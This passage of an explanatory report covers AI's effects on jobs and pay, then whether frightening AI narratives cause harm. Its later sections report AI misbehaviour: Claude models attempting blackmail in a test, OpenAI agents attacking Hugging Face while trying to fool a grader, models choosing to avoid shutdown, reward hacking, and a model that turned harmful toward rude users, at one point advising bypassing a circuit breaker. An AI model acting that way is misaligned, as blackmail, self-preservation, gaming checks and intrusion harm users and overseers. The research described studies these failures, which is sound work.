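The estimate assumes that office employment would have kept growing at its earlier rate. If growth would have slowed anyway, for example because the population is ageing, the true gap is smaller. RAISE US also has a reason to draw attention to the gap, because its mission is to help workers adapt to AI. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it has more than $500 million for this work and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

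The researchers name higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic as other possible causes. The US central bank raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in mid-2023. When borrowing is expensive, companies tend to postpone projects that will take years to pay off, so they need fewer engineers, analysts and managers. The early timing fits interest rates better than AI, since few companies had reorganised their work around AI by April 2023. But the gap for young workers in ADP's data kept widening long after rates had peaked, which fits the interest-rate explanation less well.

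Over-hiring can explain why office employment fell, but not so easily why it fell below its earlier trend. A company that hired too many people in 2021 would normally cut back to that trend and then start growing again. Statements by company bosses do not settle whether AI is the cause, because blaming AI for job cuts makes a boss sound more modern than admitting to over-hiring.

### More code, but not much more software

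Programming is the best test of what happens when AI takes over a large part of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of the proposed code changes, and there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped partly by letting the share of changes reviewed by at least one person fall from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

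The developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes, so quality had not obviously collapsed. But this was one company, some faults take years to appear, and the number of changes is a crude measure of useful work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how the work of more than 100,000 developers changed after they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, these developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, and people did not spend more time on apps overall.

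A company could match its previous coding activity with 36% of its programmers (1 ÷ 2.8), but it would still need 77% of them (1 ÷ 1.3) to match its previous number of releases. If it wanted 30% more releases, it would need all of them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links. People still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and faster coding does not speed up those steps. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. In the standard formula, if AI and people start with equal weight, a value of 0.25 means that unlimited AI effort would raise output by at most 26% unless people also did more.

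That limit lasts only as long as the remaining steps require people. In the past, new tasks kept people employed. Reviewing AI's code is a new task of this kind, but AI already does much of it at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Output and pay

If AI were replacing workers across the whole economy, output per hour of human work should jump. For example, if AI took over a tenth of all working hours and companies produced the same amount as before, output per hour would rise by 11%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US increase in output per hour at 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous 12 years but close to the average since 1947.

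In the latest quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not grow. Early automation might look like this, but productivity figures vary widely from quarter to quarter, and officials often revise them.

Workers are meanwhile getting a smaller share of what the economy produces. *Labour's share*, the part of business output that goes to pay and benefits, fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest in the bureau's figures since the series began in 1947. On a broader measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since at least 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the whole economy's income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

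Pay can rise even as workers' share of income falls. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year. Output per hour rose much faster, so most of the gain went to profits and other income from property. If this continues, living standards will depend more and more on who owns companies and their machines.

AI cannot have caused most of the fall in workers' share of national income, because most of it came before ChatGPT. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least two-thirds of the decline had happened by about 2010. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), credits the recent productivity gains mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment.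 He thinks the share could still fall below 50%, because new technology often benefits a few large firms first. In the 1990s, wages caught up once cheaper software had spread through the economy, but Roytburg warns that they may not catch up on the same timetable with AI.

### Can workers adjust in time?

Many economists expect disruption but not mass unemployment. A 2025 study by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated that generative AI could affect the jobs of about a quarter of the world's workers to some degree. It concluded that most of these jobs are more likely to change than to disappear (reported in Greathouse, 2026, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*). Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics, estimated in 2024 that companies would find it worthwhile to automate only about 5% of tasks with AI within ten years. His estimate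 relied on studies of tools that are now far out of date.

In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect more change. They think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers (the range is 6 million to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations. That is a small number compared with normal American hiring, about five million people a month, but these workers often can't get the new jobs. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce, about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential, and only one worker in seven could switch with little or no retraining.

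Other people expect much faster change. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period ends in 2030, so the forecast has not failed yet, but ADP's data up to June 2026 show nothing close to it.

The speed of job losses matters because unemployment depends on how many people lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones. If 2% of workers lose their jobs to AI each year and take six months to find another, AI adds about one percentage point to unemployment. If 10% lose their jobs each year and take a full year to find another, it adds about ten points. Finding a job would probably also take longer if more people were looking.

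Even modest job losses can do lasting damage if they are concentrated in particular places. Economists have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated at least two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was a small part of the workforce, yet many of the worst-affected towns still had lower employment a decade later. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should therefore aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

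A large disruption to jobs within years is a serious fear as of December 2026. AI can already do much of the work in some office jobs, and it has improved faster than most forecasters expected. No national figures yet show that the disruption has begun, and the weak links in programming suggest it could take longer than AI's abilities alone would imply.

### Could paid work end?

For paid work to end, machines would have to do nearly everything that people pay for, including jobs nobody has thought of yet. Predictions of when this will happen are decades apart. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation,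 the date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together, and the gap suggests that even experts find it hard to think about this question.

In 2024, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how wages could change as AI automates work. Wages can keep rising forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do and automation is slow enough. But if there is a limit to how hard people's tasks can be, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they may start to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. The model cannot establish which case is real, but it shows why good wages today do not rule out a collapse later.

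A common argument is that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because computers are scarce and their owners would use them where they earn the most. Suppose a computer rents for $100 an hour because drug researchers will pay that much, and in an hour it can do four hours of a bookkeeper's work. A human bookkeeper who charges less than $25 an hour is then cheaper. But if companies build so many computers that the rent falls to $4 an hour, the bookkeeper has to charge less than $1 an hour to compete. People would still have work, but it might not pay enough to live on.

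People may also prefer that humans do some kinds of work. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since the late 1990s, and fans still pay to watch humans play. Parents may want a human nanny, and a defendant may want a human judge. These preferences could protect many jobs. But only a few chess players make a living from the game, and customers may care less about having a person do the work when a machine costs a hundredth as much.

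Economists can describe how paid work could end, so this fear is not a myth. But it is much more speculative than the other two, because machines would have to do physical as well as mental work and learn new jobs as readily as people do. As of December 2026, robots still cannot do most manual jobs, and Patel himself says that models lack basic learning abilities. A ten-year-old today will probably look for a first job in the 2030s. Under some of these forecasts there would be hardly any jobs by then, and under others there would be plenty, though perhaps not office jobs.

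## Do frightening stories about AI do harm themselves?

A warning about AI can do harm even if the danger it describes is real. Critics say talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and benefits the companies that issue the warnings, and that describing AI in human terms misleads readers. Some researchers also suspect that stories about hostile machines make the models trained on them behave worse.

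### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Nature* made the best-known case that frightening stories about AI do harm in a June 2023 editorial. Price, who wrote his rule about ignoring risks partly in reply, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial's first main complaint was that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second was that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. That August, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* that people should concentrate on the harm AI already does, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

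Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that researchers and policymakers have limited time and money, so they should spend most of it on urgent problems and leave superintelligence for later. This assumes that superintelligence is a long way off. In July 2025, the article found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Nobody could write that now. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that none of the conditions for a takeover had appeared in 60 years, whereas job losses and concentrated power were plain to see. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Present harms may still deserve more attention, but the case for that can't rest on what AI couldn't do in 2025.

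*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether frightening headlines change what people worry about. The study consisted of three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would not differ between groups.

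The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third experiment, the largest, found no such drop. Its participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

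This is good evidence against one version of the claim, that talk of extinction makes the public care less about bias or fraud. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. A foundation with a fixed budget has to spend less on one risk to spend more on another, and a parliament with time for only one AI law a year faces a similar trade-off. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage.

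Swoboda and colleagues look at money and laws. For talk of extinction to do harm, they argue, it would have to increase hype, executives' influence, and corporate and political attention to the future, and these changes would then have to draw effort away from present harms. They find little support for these links. For example, in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Funding for organisations that work on AI ethics had also not fallen. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the researchers acknowledge that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time cleaning up training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

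Examples like these cannot show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, $8 million of it on present harms. Because of warnings about extinction, it raises the total to $15 million and splits the money equally between present harms and extinction risks. Present harms now get $7.5 million, slightly less than before. If the foundation had doubled the total to $20 million, they would have got $10 million, even though their share would still have fallen from 80% to 50%. To measure distraction, researchers would need to know how funders, lawmakers and experts would otherwise have spent their money and time, and nobody has worked this out.

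Politicians have still taken the argument seriously. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view but objects that concentrating on immediate harms doesn't adequately describe the dangers for poorer countries either.

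As of December 2026, the best available test does not support the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public. It is still unclear whether such talk diverts money, laws and expertise.

### Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

A company that calls its product dangerous may also be telling customers and investors how powerful it is. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who helped expose errors in face-analysis programs, has questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. She sees their warnings as a diversion. Warnings could also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, a requirement OpenAI could meet more easily than a start-up could.

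Investment did rise along with the warnings. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because its success both attracted investors and alarmed people. They add that companies in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco firms did. Frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to ask for more of it. Some AI companies have also behaved as if they wanted less discussion of risk. In 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety concerns to regulators.

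Public warnings about AI can also expose companies to lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competition law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

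The lawsuit gives some support to both sides. A company that cared only about its profits would be unlikely to invite such a case for publicity. But a joint slowdown could also be profitable, since the leading companies would avoid an expensive race and keep their customers. The subscribers allege that there was an agreement, but no court has yet found that there was one.

A warning from someone who stands to gain by it is still evidence of danger, though weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that a company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. The company's warning should then raise their estimate to only about 14%. If an independent scientist would warn about it 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, the scientist's warning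 should raise the estimate from 10% to 40%. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters that some warnings come from people with less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company.

The self-interest argument is most useful for judging what companies ask for, because a company can believe its own warnings and still prefer the remedy that suits it. A company that asks for outsiders to inspect its models would give up some control, while one that asks for rules only the largest companies can meet may be protecting its market.

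### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who studied AI in elections, reject both the industry's grand promises and its warnings of doom. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that it will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Similarly, once a better AI model exists, companies have to turn it into products, and customers have to learn to use them and reorganise their work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

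If superintelligence is about to arrive, it may make sense to let only a few closely watched companies build the strongest models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this restriction would make society more fragile by concentrating power and leaving fewer people able to find and fix problems. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing to withstand many kinds of harm, for example by improving computer security and requiring companies to report incidents.

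They have since made the argument more precise. In a September 2025 guide, they explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. That November they wrote a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and some of his *AI 2027* co-authors, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI able to do essentially everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about how likely that was.

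Events in 2026 fit parts of this view. Programmers who used AI agents produced far more code but only 30% more releases, which is the kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But AI's abilities in mathematics have grown much faster than most people expected, and some harms can happen before AI is widely adopted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had reorganised its work around them. Better monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor would support, might have stopped the attack within hours.

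If AI companies hoped their warnings would bring them helpful federal rules in the United States, they have had little success. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

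Trump's tone has changed more than his policy. Industry warnings, voters' worries and news of break-ins by AI agents all reached him in the same few months, so it's impossible to say which mattered most.

### Does human-like language mislead readers?

People often describe AI with words that normally apply to humans, saying that a model "hallucinates", "thinks" or "refuses". Bender has criticised "hallucinates" because it suggests that a model has experiences and perceives things. Freire and colleagues point out that grammar adds to the problem. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the program as a speaker who means something. Critics fear that such language will lead readers to overestimate what AI can do, and then to trust it too much or fear it for the wrong reasons.

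Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Between January and May 2026, they had Americans answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about it. One group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Another read the same article with those words replaced by "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read human-like or plain descriptions of recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. After the researchers removed people who had not read carefully, 815 participants remained.

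The wording made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, whom they blamed for its mistakes, and whether they expected it to replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This is more informative than failing to find an effect, because the method distinguishes evidence that wording doesn't matter from a lack of evidence either way.

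The content of an article mattered more. A fifth group of 97 people read texts that openly warned of catastrophe, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety tests. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. Hou and colleagues also report that this group began to describe AI in more human-like terms in their own writing, but the evidence for this is weak by the standard they apply elsewhere in the paper.

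Hou and colleagues acknowledge that one reading session can't show what years of human-like language do to people. Both versions of the articles discussed "AI", which already suggests a mind. Reading about a chatbot is also different from talking to one that calls itself "I" and remembers the user's birthday. The null result is a good reason to doubt that a journalist who writes "the model thinks" is frightening the public. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of companies designing chatbots to seem human.

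A live event may change minds more than an article. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

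Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only move in large jumps. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

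The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and the comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 people there. The median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no comparison group, some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and the speaker helped to write the paper. Still, the survey suggests that a single evening can change newcomers' estimates. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the new estimates are more accurate than the old ones, which a survey of opinions cannot measure.

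### Do stories about hostile AI make models worse?

Language models learn from novels about murderous computers, film summaries and research papers on how AI might deceive people, so they may imitate the machines described there. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, calls it "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had already predicted online. This may be because the predictions were right, because researchers find only the behaviour they look for, or because the models learned the behaviour from the predictions.

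In May 2026 Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" for its models' attempts at blackmail in the test at a fictional company, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The underlying research, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious and says the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The researchers had also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether it was a side effect of training the model to be capable. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats and not agents with tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from text.

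They had two main reasons for thinking so. First, in a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were playing another character. Second, models misbehaved less after being trained on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on a large set of such stories, along with documents about the principles Claude should follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

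This does not prove that bad stories caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without the hostile stories to see whether it would still resort to blackmail. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test, but later models still broke into real companies' systems in 2026.

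In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test by training small models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The researchers gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how often they chose the bad one. The researchers had written extra documents to match some of the scenarios but not others, to see whether any effect would spread.

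| What the model read about AI | Bad choices on questions matching the extra documents | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. But adding bad examples did little harm, and none on the separate questions. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. This probably worked better than removing text about AI because many of the examples described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AI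 had no example to follow.

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training to make them chat assistants. The one trained on documents about good behaviour still did best, making 9% bad choices compared with 34% for the ordinary model when both were told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model may need to recognise bad behaviour before further training can remove it.

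The experiment provides little evidence about novels in particular, because the filter removed technical papers and news about AI as well as science fiction, and the added documents were a similar mixture. The models were also far too small to work as agents, so the experiment tested only which answers they picked, not how they acted.

Human characters in stories may influence AI models more than evil robots do. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories about people, with no AI in them. In 100 of the stories, a helpful person responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. In one conversation, it first gave safe advice about an electrical fault, then recommended bypassing the circuit breaker after the user insulted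 it. When trained only on harmless stories, the model gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

The model copied characters more often if they resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the model mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. A story about a polite assistant who takes revenge on a rude boss might therefore affect a chatbot more than one about a killer robot. However, the researchers gave the model extra training concentrated on these stories, which is likely to have a stronger effect than the same stories scattered through trillions of words.

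### What else could explain the behaviour?

The best-developed rival explanation is that models learn to misbehave from the tasks in their later training. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that this training matters much more than anything a model has read. When developers repeatedly reward a model for solving hard problems, it may learn to treat rules as obstacles. The organisation published *AI 2027*, so it has an interest in defending frightening scenarios. But it can point to a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Models that had read invented documents about Claude cheating on tasks cheated more themselves, but simple further training removed most of the effect.

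The attack on Hugging Face fits this explanation better than the one about fiction, because the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic grader. Films might still influence what an agent does once it has started to break the rules.

The two explanations can also work together. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that a model that learned to cheat on its tasks could start to misbehave much more widely. Standard safety training made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used extra documents to break the link between cheating and being bad. The model had apparently learned from human writing that cheats are villains, so once it had cheated, it behaved like a villain in other ways too.

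As of December 2026, there is good evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but only weak evidence that science fiction caused any real incident. Even if it had, asking novelists and researchers to keep quiet would be a poor remedy. One more story makes almost no difference among the millions that models already learn from, and their silence would make real dangers harder to discuss. AI companies choose the training text, so they can leave some stories out, label them as examples of bad behaviour, or add better ones. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about good behaviour lowered their models' average scores on tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points.
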